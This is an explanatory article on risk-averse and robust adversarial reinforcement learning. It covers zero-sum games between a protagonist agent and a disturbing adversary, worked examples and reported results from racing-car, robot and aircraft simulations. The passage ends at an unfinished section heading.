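# Risk-averse robust reinforcement learning with an adversary and an ensemble of value estimates

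## Reinforcement learning, disturbances and rare disasters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and increasingly chooses the actions that earn more. Suppose engineers train an agent to drive a car on a simulated racetrack, with a small reward for progress and a large penalty for hitting the wall. After enough laps, it drives well. Then a gust of wind pushes the car sideways, or the steering jerks to the right for a second, and the car is travelling at an angle the agent never encountered in training. Its good record on an undisturbed track gives little assurance about how it will respond.

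Robust reinforcement learning is the study of training methods that keep an agent competent under such disturbances. Some methods add a second agent, the adversary, which learns to push the car off course while the first agent, the protagonist, learns to drive despite it. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) comb​ined this adversarial training with a measure of risk and tested it on a simulated racing car much like this one.

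### How the car learns

At each time step the car is in a *state*, described by its position, speed and heading, or by a camera image that stands in for them. It takes an *action*, such as steering left while accelerating. The car's *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. After each action, the simulator returns a *reward* $r$ and a new state. If these depend only on the current state, the action and chance, the setup is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

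The car should care about more than the next reward, since a fast line into a bend can end in the wall. Its aim is therefore the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment $t$ on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 100 steps ahead weighs about 37% as much as a crash now. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return, averaged over all chance outcomes, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A car that had the Q-values of the best possible policy would need no further planning, because it could take the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

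It has to estimate them from experience. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed a simple way to do so. The car keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

The bracket is a new estimate of the return: the reward just received plus the discounted best value in the table for the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old entry moves toward this estimate. Suppose the entry is 10, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. An uneventful step with reward 1, into a state whose best value is 10, gives a bracket of 10.9 and raises the entry to 10.09. If the same action instead ends the run in a crash with reward −100, the entry drops to −1, but the car can learn from a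 crash this way only if one happens.

A table doesn't work for a car that sees the track through a camera, because the camera will almost never produce exactly the same image twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network called the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes the last four frames of video as input and outputs one Q-value for each available action. With the same settings for every game, it beat earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games.

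To train such a network, the algorithm drives the car, usually choosing the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one, and stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer*. It then draws random batches from the buffer and adjusts the network to move $Q(s,a)$ toward the bracket in the formula above. Drawing at random breaks up runs of similar consecutive frames. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off. The bracket itself contains Q-values, so if they changed with every adjustment, the target for $Q(s,a)$ would change too. Later versions of the DQN therefore take these Q-values from a *target network*, a frozen copy that the algorithm refreshes only at intervals.

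The car learns about walls only from the transitions in its buffer. If no stored run ends in a certain kind of crash, the Q-values of the moves that lead to it are extrapolated and may be far too high.

### What can push it off course

Engineers usually train in simulation because real crashes are expensive, and a simulator is only an imitation of the road. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, describe the resulting loss of performance as the reality gap, and they separate disturbances of what the agent observes from disturbances of how the environment behaves. For the car it helps to divide the matter a little more finely:

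- forces, such as a gust of wind or a bump from another car;
- actions, when the policy picks "left" and the wheels turn right;
- physical parameters, when the road is more slippery or the car heavier than in the simulator;
- observations, when the camera image is noisy or doctored although the car is exactly where it should be.

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a test suite of more than sixty tasks around a similar scheme and added errors in the reward that the agent observes. A disturbance can be random or adversarial, and it can occur at every step or once per run. When they tested existing algorithms, including some designed for robustness, many did not perform well on the harder tasks even when only one stage of the process was disturbed.

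These categories overlap more than the list suggests. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) point out that higher friction acts like an extra force at the points of contact, against the direction of motion. They hypothesize that an agent that withstands every force an adversary can apply will also withstand wrong values of friction or mass, so their adversary pushes on the body of a simulated robot. The adversary of Pan and colleagues instead takes over the car's controls for one step at a time. Pinto and colleagues had already described a similar design, in which a student driver and an instructor compete for control of a dual-control car. They called it naive because an adversary in a simulator could have powers that the driver lacks.

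Neither adversary falsifies what the protagonist sees. Doctored observations have a literature of their own, which grew out of attacks on image classifiers.

### Why random variation seldom finds the crash

The classical remedy for the reality gap is to train on many randomised versions of the environment. The simulator draws a new friction coefficient, mass or wind for each run, and researchers hope the real road will look like one more variation. This does help, since a car trained on wet, dry and icy tracks is at least partly prepared for rain.

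Pan and colleagues object that such training guards only against common situations. A single wrong move rarely wrecks a car, because the driver has time to steer back. A crash takes several wrong moves in the same direction, which random disturbances seldom produce. Their car has nine possible moves, each combining steering left, straight or right with accelerating, coasting or braking (the printed list repeats one rightward move and omits a leftward one, evidently by mistake). A disturbance that picks among the nine at random steers right one time in three, so five rightward moves in a row come up once in $3^5 = 243$ attempts, and ten in a row once in 59,049. Random crashes are even rarer than these figures suggest, since a competent driver corrects course between pushes. An opponent that has learned where the wall is can push right every time.

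Pan and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two runs of an ordinary DQN driver in TORCS, a racing simulator. A trained adversary forced the car rightward into the wall, while random perturbations changed its path less. The two runs show how the mechanism works, but they are too few to show how often it operates.

Randomised physics has a similar weakness. A slippery road makes every bend harder, but it does not steer the car towards the wall. A randomised steering fault comes closer to doing so because it always pulls the same way, but the car can learn to correct for a constant pull. An adversary can wait until the car is already close to the edge before disturbing it.

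Pinto and colleagues add that nobody can list every parameter in which a simulator might differ from the world. Sampling disturbances directly is also impractical, because there may be more possible disturbances than possible actions, so any feasible number of runs covers the combinations very thinly. They also criticise randomised training for maximising average performance over the sampled environments, since a policy with a good average can still fail badly in some of them. One answer, which they credit to Rajeswaran and others, is to keep drawing parameters at random but train on the worst few per cent of the runs. This gives bad outcomes more weight, but a crash has to occur in the sample before the method can select it.

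### Equal averages, unequal danger

The trouble with averages is easy to see in a small example. Let the car choose between two policies, and ignore discounting. The careful policy keeps to the middle of the road and earns 10 on every lap. The bold policy shaves the wall and earns 11 on 99 laps out of 100; on the remaining lap it also crashes, which costs 100 and leaves −89. The expected returns are

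$$\text{careful: } 1.00 \times 10 = 10$$

$$\text{bold: } 0.99 \times 11 + 0.01 \times (-89) = 10.89 - 0.89 = 10$$

An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between the two policies. If the bold policy crashed once in 200 laps instead, its expected return would rise to 10.5, and the agent would choose it. That choice is correct if the goal is to maximise expected return, but the passenger may prefer a goal that gives more weight to avoiding crashes.

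Learning from samples makes this problem worse. The chance that the bold policy completes 100 laps without a crash is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. When that happens, the bold policy averages 11 and looks strictly better than the careful one.

An adversary can make the crash happen more often during training, so that the estimates reflect it. Separately, the agent can maximise the expected return minus a penalty for risk. Pan and colleagues do both, but they measure risk as the disagreement among several estimates of the Q-value, not as the spread of returns in this example.

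### From robust control to a learning opponent

The idea of training against an opponent comes from control engineering. Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper that they developed into a journal article in 2005, started from H∞ ("H-infinity") control, a theory of how to design controllers from models that are known to be imperfect. The theory treats error in the model as a disturbance that drives the real system away from its predicted course. For example, if the simulator understates the car's weight, the car may run wide in every bend. Morimoto and Doya note that disturbances from modelling errors can be strongly correlated, in which case the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may fail. Pan and colleagues later found the same weakness in random perturbations.

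H∞ control prepares for the worst disturbance within limits, and Morimoto and Doya turned that preparation into a game between two learners. An "actor" chooses the control $u$ and a "disturber" chooses the disturbance $w$. The actor tries to maximise, and the disturber to minimise, the discounted total over time of

$$r(x,u) + c^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the state and $c$ a constant. The second term grows with the size of the disturbance. Since the disturber wants a low total, it pays for every push, and it will push hard only where that does enough damage to be worth the price. A large $c$ makes the disturber timid. If $c$ is too small, the game has no usable solution.

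They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. Two controllers, one robust and one standard, learned the task with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both succeeded under those conditions, and the standard controller needed fewer swings. With a weight of 3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the robust controller still swung the pendulum up and the standard one could not. One pendulum and one change of conditions are limited evidence, but in this test robustness made the controller slower under the training conditions.

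Pinto and colleagues brought the idea to deep neural networks in 2017 with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which a learned adversary applies forces to the protagonist and receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. Choosing the adversary's strength is a persistent difficulty. With no force the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and with too much the protagonist can never do its task. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge to explain why no single strength suits every situation. An agent can recover from a violent disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance on a bridge it has to cross makes the task impossible however long it trains. They therefore adjust the attack from state to state, so that a fixed fraction of the gap between the undisturbed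 and the worst-case return always remains achievable.

Pan and colleagues introduced risk-averse robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARARL) in 2019. It keeps the learned adversary and trains several Q-value estimates for each agent, so that the protagonist avoids actions on which its estimates disagree and the adversary seeks them out.

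## The zero-sum game between protagonist and adversary

When a second learner produces the disturbances, the car no longer faces a Markov decision process, because its reward and next state depend on the adversary's action as well as its own, and the adversary keeps changing its behaviour. The standard model is the two-player zero-sum Markov game, which both RARL and RARARL use.

### The game and its value

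The game has six parts:

- a set of states $S$, which both players observe;
- a set of actions $A_1$ for the protagonist, such as the nine moves of the car;
- a set of actions $A_2$ for the adversary, which may be quite different, such as gusts of wind from either side;
- a transition law $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ when the protagonist plays $a$ and the adversary plays $b$ in state $s$;
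- a reward $r(s,a,b)$, which goes to the protagonist, while the adversary receives $-r(s,a,b)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

"Zero-sum" means that the two rewards add up to zero at every step, so the adversary gains exactly what the protagonist loses and has no other objective.

If the protagonist follows policy $\mu$ and the adversary follows policy $\nu$, the protagonist's expected return from state $s$ is

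$$V^{\mu,\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

A cautious protagonist looks for the policy with the best worst-case value, $\max_\mu \min_\nu V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$. The adversary looks for the policy that minimizes the value of the protagonist's best reply, which gives $\min_\nu \max_\mu V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$. The first value never exceeds the second. If they are equal, their common value is the minimax value of the game, and a pair of policies that attains it is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

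They are equal when the states and actions are finite in number, the discount factor is below 1, and both players may use *mixed* policies, which choose actions at random with set probabilities. John von Neumann proved this for games with a single move in 1928, and Lloyd Shapley extended it to discounted Markov games in 1953. Shapley's equation for the value is

$$V^*(s) = \max_x \min_y \sum_{a,b} x(a)\,y(b)\left[r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V^*(s')\right]$$

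where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' probabilities for their actions in state $s$. The bracket is the same "reward plus discounted future" as in Q-learning. The maximum over one player's actions has given way to the solution of a small game, with one row for each action of the protagonist and one column for each action of the adversary.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose the car is passing a wall on its right, with grass on its left, and only the next reward matters. The car steers left or right, and at the same moment the adversary pushes it left or right. Opposite movements cancel out. Two movements to the left put the car on the grass, and two to the right put it in the wall. The protagonist's rewards are

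| | Adversary pushes right | Adversary pushes left |
|---|---|---|
| **Car steers left** | 4 | 0 |
| **Car steers right** | −12 | 4 |

Without randomness, the car's safest choice is to steer left, which guarantees 0. The adversary can't guarantee holding the car below 4, because the car has a reply worth 4 to either push. So the max-min is 0 and the min-max is 4, and the gap between them is the advantage of seeing the other player's move before choosing your own.

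Now suppose the car steers left with probability $p$. Its expected reward is $4p - 12(1-p) = 16p - 12$ if the adversary pushes right and $4(1-p)$ if the adversary pushes left. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $p = 0.8$, where both are 0.8. If the adversary pushes right with probability $q$, the car's expected reward is $4q$ from steering left and $4 - 16q$ from steering right. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $q = 0.2$, where both are again 0.8. Mixed strategies therefore remove the gap between what the car can guarantee and what the adversary can hold it to. Both are 0.8, which is the value of the game.

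At this equilibrium the adversary pushes the car towards the wall only one time in five, even though hitting the wall causes all the serious damage. The car guards that side so often that pushing it onto the grass usually works just as well for the adversary.

The same table shows how learning can fail to arrive there. If each player in turn switches to its best reply while the other keeps its policy fixed, the two cycle forever. When the car steers left, the adversary learns to push left. The car then learns to steer right, the adversary learns to push right, and the car goes back to steering left. Wherever training stops, the adversary has a reply that holds the car to 0 or −12. Real learners change their policies gradually and act partly at random, which may damp the cycle, but taking turns does not guarantee that it will.

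### RARL in 2017

RARL takes turns in just this way. Pinto and colleagues state that max-min equals min-max in their game, citing earlier mathematical work. Their robots have continuous states and actions, however, and their policies are neural networks, so the theorem for finite games does not by itself cover what they trained. They judged it too costly to solve a small game at every data point. Instead they hoped to approach the equilibrium by applying ordinary reinforcement learning to each player:

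1. Both policy networks start with random weights.
2. The adversary's network is frozen. The protagonist plays a batch of runs against it, and a standard algorithm adjusts the protagonist to earn more. This step repeats a set number of times.
3. The protagonist's network is frozen. The adversary plays new runs, and the same algorithm adjusts it using the negated rewards, again a set number of times.
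4. The procedure returns to step 2 and continues until the policies settle or the training budget runs out.

The frozen opponent is part of the environment for whichever player is learning, so a single-agent algorithm works unchanged. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a policy can move in one update. They kept retraining the adversary because a protagonist that always faces the same one could learn little more than how to counter its particular behaviour.

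Each of the five tasks was to control a simulated machine in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is still a common test bed. The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. Each method produced 50 policies per task, trained from different random starting points. Training took 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other machines. The best policy from each method earned the following rewards when tested without disturbance.

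| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (a three-link swimmer) | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged jumper) | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker) | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

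RARL's best policy scored about 7% higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL beat the baseline on all four of these harder tasks. Its advantage on Swimmer and Hopper therefore came from producing fewer poor policies. That is useful in itself, because in 2017 only a small fraction of training runs on a task like Walker2d produced a stable gait.

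To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies held up better than the baseline's, but they had already trained against similar adversaries. A more informative test changed the mass of the robot's torso or the friction of the ground, with no adversary present. RARL's policies lost less reward than the baseline's for most combinations of mass and friction, which supports the idea that training against adversarial forces prepares a robot for errors in the simulator's physics.

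The adversary's behaviour was also easy to understand. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more and risked leaving its track. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down. It pushed the hopper horizontally during flight and lifted it slightly on landing to reduce its grip on the ground.

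The only baseline in these experiments was TRPO without an adversary, so they did not show whether random forces of the same size would have worked as well. But they did establish the turn-taking game as the standard comparison for later methods.

### How the training goes wrong

Too much force can make the task impossible, as on the narrow bridge, but an adversary can also become too strong through learning, even if its forces stay the same. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) observes that on systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. For example, an adversary needs little skill to knock over a robot that can barely stand. The runs then consist mostly of falls, from which the protagonist learns little about walking, and it may end up less robust than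 before.

Even without a lopsided contest, taking turns can wreck the system. In 2020 Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined RARL's scheme on linear-quadratic systems, a basic model of control theory in which the state changes linearly and the costs are squares. In one dimension the state $x$ follows

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t$$

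where $u$ is the protagonist's control and $w$ the adversary's disturbance. The cost of each step is $Q x^2 + R_u u^2 - R_w w^2$. The protagonist minimises the total and the adversary maximises it, and the last term makes the adversary pay for its pushes, much as in Morimoto and Doya's game. Each player's policy is a single number, $K$ or $L$, with $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$. At every step the state is then multiplied by $A - BK - CL$. If this factor lies between −1 and 1, the state dies away. Otherwise it fails to settle or grows without limit, the total cost loses its meaning, and learning cannot continue.

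In their example $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$ and $C = -0.15$, which makes the factor $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$, with $Q = R_u = 1$ and $R_w = 2.0736$. The equilibrium lies at $K = -5.50$ and $L = 0.88$, where the factor is a comfortable 0.36. Zhang, Hu and Başar tried two starting points:

- **$K = -4.6$, no disturbance.** The factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. With $K$ frozen, the adversary's updates raise $L$ until the factor passes 1 and the state explodes. Both the damage from a push and its price grow with the square of the push. This controller lets disturbances linger long enough for the damage to exceed the price, so a bigger push always pays and the adversary has no best policy at which to stop.
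- **$K = -6.6$, no disturbance.** This controller can withstand the worst adversary. The adversary trains to its best reply, $L = -2.56$, and the system remains stable with a factor of −0.65. Then the adversary is frozen and the protagonist trains, and its updates drive the system out of the stable region.

The second failure occurs because the protagonist, which is meant to stabilize the system, can gain from a large state when the adversary is frozen. In the example, the frozen adversary keeps pushing in proportion to $x$, at a cost to itself of $2.0736 \times 2.56^2 \approx 13.6$ per unit of $x^2$. The game is zero-sum, so the protagonist gains the same amount. The protagonist's own cost is $1 + K^2$ per unit of $x^2$, so once $|K|$ falls below about 3.5, it makes a net gain on each step that grows with $x^2$. Its best plan is then to let the state grow. An adversary that could adapt would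 immediately stop incurring this cost.

To fix this, Zhang, Hu and Başar have the protagonist take one small step, then train the adversary all the way to its best reply before the protagonist moves again. They prove that if the first controller can withstand the worst adversary, every later one can too, and the process converges to the equilibrium. They also give a method for finding such a first controller. The proof depends on the fact that, in linear-quadratic games, every point where both gradients vanish is an equilibrium. One NeurIPS reviewer praised the paper in 2020 but listed as a limitation that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. The examples show that RARL can fail on a system with one state variable and exact gradients, but they don't mean it will fail on a given task, since it did train walking robots in 2017.

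### Noise, curricula and ratios

Neural networks lack the convenient property. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, illustrate the difficulty with a game in which the protagonist picks a number $\theta$ to maximise, and the adversary a number $\omega$ to minimise,

$$f(\theta,\omega) = \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$$

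The equilibrium is at $\theta = \omega = 0$, where $f = 0$. But both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega = 0.5$, and there $f = -0.25$, the worst possible outcome for the protagonist. It could earn 0 by switching to $\theta = 0$, but its gradient is zero because the slope is flat at a minimum, just as it is at a maximum. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient updates, in the limit of small steps, get stuck on this curve if they start with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5.

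Their method, MixedNE-LD, adds random noise to every update of both players:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta f + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi, \qquad \omega \leftarrow \omega - \eta\,\nabla_\omega f + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi'$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ sets the amount of noise, and $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are independent Gaussian draws. This is Langevin dynamics, a technique for sampling from a probability distribution. In principle each player samples from a distribution of policies, which corresponds to a mixed equilibrium over network weights. In the small game the noise pushes the players off the curve, and on average they move towards the equilibrium. The algorithm still returns a single protagonist when training ends. Kamalaruban and colleagues claim only that sampling makes training more stable, and they leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is the better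 goal.

The MixedNE-LD experiments covered eight MuJoCo tasks with five random seeds each. In training, the robot executed a blend of 90% of the protagonist's action and 10% of the adversary's, whereas the adversary in RARL applies forces. The tests then changed the robot's mass or the friction, without any adversary. MixedNE-LD outperformed two gradient methods overall, and it succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where an earlier method for blended actions had failed. Two details weaken the comparison. The search for good noise settings covered 24 combinations for MixedNE-LD and six for the other methods. Also, an ordinary agent trained with Langevin noise and no adversary did as well as or better than gradient methods trained on the full game, so some of the robustness may come from the noise rather than the adversary.

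Another way to keep the game learnable is to start with an adversary that acts almost at random. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2024) introduced quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), which controls the adversary's randomness with a "temperature". As the temperature falls, the adversary chooses the most damaging action more reliably. In the game beside the wall, a fully random adversary pushes each way half the time, so steering left earns the car 2 on average and steering right loses it 4. The car therefore first learns to stay away from the wall, and it needs to account for the grass only later, when the adversary has become more rational. The curriculum ends with a fully rational adversary, though, so engineers still have to choose a maximum force against which the task remains possible.

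Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change what the adversary is trying to achieve. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), replaces the total cost with

$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k \rVert^2\right]}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a step and $w$ the disturbance. The controller minimises $J$ and the adversary maximises it. They work with the logarithm, whose gradient for the adversary is

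$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}$$

The adversary therefore gains from a larger push only if it raises the cost by a greater percentage than it raises the squared disturbance. Doubling every push quadruples $J_2$, so the adversary benefits only if the cost more than quadruples. Morimoto and Doya's penalty on disturbances had a similar purpose, but someone had to choose its constant, whereas here the penalty adjusts automatically.

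If the car or robot incurs some cost even when undisturbed, the adversary can make the ratio very large by barely pushing, because the denominator is then close to zero. The algorithm limits this incentive to do nothing by adding 1 to the size of each denominator in the gradient. Lee and Lee borrow the ratio from H∞ control but state that it has none of that theory's guarantees.

The experiments compared CoDRA with six other methods on two MuJoCo tasks, balancing a single and a double pendulum on a cart, with 20 random seeds per method. All the methods were versions of DDPG, a relative of the deep Q-network that handles continuous actions. In the tests, a constant sideways force replaced the learned adversaries. The table gives the mean cost, where lower is better, for CoDRA and the best competitor in each condition.

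| Task | Test force | CoDRA | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| Double pendulum | 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Double pendulum | 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Single pendulum | 0 | 1.91 | 0.59 (RARL) |
| Single pendulum | 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (RARL) |

On the double pendulum at force 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with the five competitors in the main comparison. At force 6, above the training limit of 5, CoDRA was only marginally better. When Lee and Lee changed the masses of the two links instead, CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for the best competitor. On the single pendulum, CoDRA had no advantage, and the reported differences were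 within the variation between seeds. Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary does the most harm, as on the double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode. Results from two small tasks are only weak evidence for this explanation.

Among the competing methods, training with random forces surprisingly beat RARL on the double pendulum at every force up to 2 and in eight of the nine mass combinations. A learned adversary therefore does not always improve on random forces, at least when it is unrestrained.

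### An aircraft and a humanoid robot

Recent engineering studies keep the turn-taking and adapt the adversary to the machine being controlled. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller to fly a simulated 4.9 kg aircraft along looping paths in wind. The adversary alters the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments on the aircraft. The limits on how far and how fast the coefficients can change come from flight data, so the adversary stays within errors that a model of this aircraft might really contain.

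For comparison, they trained controllers with random changes to the coefficients under the same limits. They trained four controllers of each kind and flew each one 1,000 times. The adversary in these tests had trained against a separate, conventional controller, so none of the learned controllers had trained against it.

| Training | Iterations | Mean path error | Largest path error, averaged over flights |
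|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Adversarial training was the worst option after 100 iterations and the best after 500. Marquis and colleagues think the shorter runs had probably not converged, since the protagonist had to learn to fly while the adversary was learning to stop it. The benefit of the longer runs is clearest in peak error, which was lower on average for all four of those controllers than for any of the eight trained on random changes. The two groups' mean errors overlap slightly. The adversary mostly kept the coefficients at their limits, as one would expect when it isn't penalized for extreme values. All of these results are from simulation, and flight tests were still to come.

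In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) abandon the zero-sum game and test their method on a real robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. They argue that nothing in a zero-sum game guarantees that the adversary keeps improving, and that a protagonist trained against a weak adversary becomes robust only to weak attacks. They therefore give the adversary its own reward for making the robot fall, tilt or wobble, and train it to maximise this reward minus the protagonist's.

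The adversary also incurs a fixed penalty for each step on which it attacks. Without the penalty, it disturbs the robot constantly, and the robot moves too cautiously everywhere. The penalty teaches the adversary to wait until the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run, it left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked just before the robot climbed a flight of stairs. The penalty needs tuning, because the robot's performance first rose and then fell as the penalty increased. The protagonist starts from a controller that can already walk, so it avoids the early contest that went badly for the aircraft.

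In simulation, walking policies trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under the learned attack, although both kinds of disturbance had the same limits. Policies trained against the adversary succeeded in 97.4% and 95.7%. On the real robot, with no adversary present, Zhang, Cao and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method on each of five terrains:

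| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Overall, the policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of 100 trials, and the one trained against the adversary succeeded in 90. The difference on grass is three trials, too few to mean much alone, but the adversary-trained policy did better on every surface, and by a large margin on slopes and stairs. The robot also attempted a 48-second dance with each policy. It lost its balance after 26 seconds with the policy trained with random disturbances and finished with the one trained against the adversary.

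## Who acts when: alternating and simultaneous moves

In RARL the players take turns learning, with one player's policy frozen while the other trains. Pan and colleagues introduced alternating control, in which the protagonist drives the car for $m$ steps, the adversary drives it for $n$ steps, and the cycle repeats. The pair $(m,n)$ is the *schedule*, and their experiments used (10, 1).

Which player acts at a given step doesn't depend on which player is learning. In RARL, as Pinto and colleagues define it, both players observe the state and act at every step, whichever of them is learning. In RARARL, only one player acts at each step, but the algorithm updates both players' Q-networks every fourth step.

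The ten-to-one ratio in Pan and colleagues' work refers to moves. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) also uses a ten-to-one ratio, but for network updates. In one of the paper's two methods, the protagonist's network receives ten updates for each one the adversary's receives. The adversary's action replaces the protagonist's at random moments in that method and is blended with it in the other.

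| Method | Who controls a step | Who learns when |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | both players, whose forces add up | one player trains against a frozen opponent |
| RARARL | the protagonist for 10 steps, then the adversary for 1 | both networks update at every fourth step |
| Replaced action | the adversary with probability 0.1, otherwise the protagonist | ten protagonist updates, then one adversary update |
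| Blended action | both players, weighted 90% to 10% | one protagonist update, then one adversary update |

### When a player has to randomise

In the game beside the wall, the car's reward depends on the order of moves. When both players move at once, the car has to randomise to guarantee itself 0.8. If one player moves first and the other sees that move, neither needs to randomise, and the car gets 0 if it moves first and 4 if the adversary does. The second player knows the reward for each of its actions, and randomising would only average those rewards, so it can't do better than choosing the best one. The first player can work out the reply to each of its actions, so it also knows what reward each will lead to.

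Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, set out the general form of such a game. Every state belongs to exactly one player, who alone chooses the action there. The optimal value is

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a Q(s,a) & \text{if } s \text{ belongs to the protagonist} \\ \min_a Q(s,a) & \text{if } s \text{ belongs to the adversary} \end{cases}$$

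With finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium always exists in which both policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, a result credited to Shapley.

In a game of simultaneous moves, a deterministic policy can fail completely. Littman demonstrated this in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) with a game of soccer on a four-by-five grid, where each player chooses one of five moves at the same time as the other. He trained some players with ordinary Q-learning, which learns deterministic policies, and others with minimax-Q, which solves a small matrix game in each state and can learn mixed policies. Each player trained for a million steps.

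A Q-learner trained against another Q-learner won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a player that Littman had programmed by hand. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learner won none of about 1,200 games against its challenger, while a minimax-Q player trained against another minimax-Q player won 37.5%. An optimal policy would have broken even, so minimax-Q had not fully converged. Littman attributes the Q-learners' losses to their challengers largely to determinism, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

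This result casts doubt on a remark by Pan and colleagues, who say their method also applies when the two players' actions are added together, as in RARL. Their agents choose the action with the highest modified Q-value, except when exploring at random. This rule suits a game with turns, but if the players moved simultaneously, an adversary could learn to predict the protagonist's choices and exploit them. RARL's policies draw actions from a learned probability distribution, so they can at least represent a mixed strategy.

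### Replacing or blending an action

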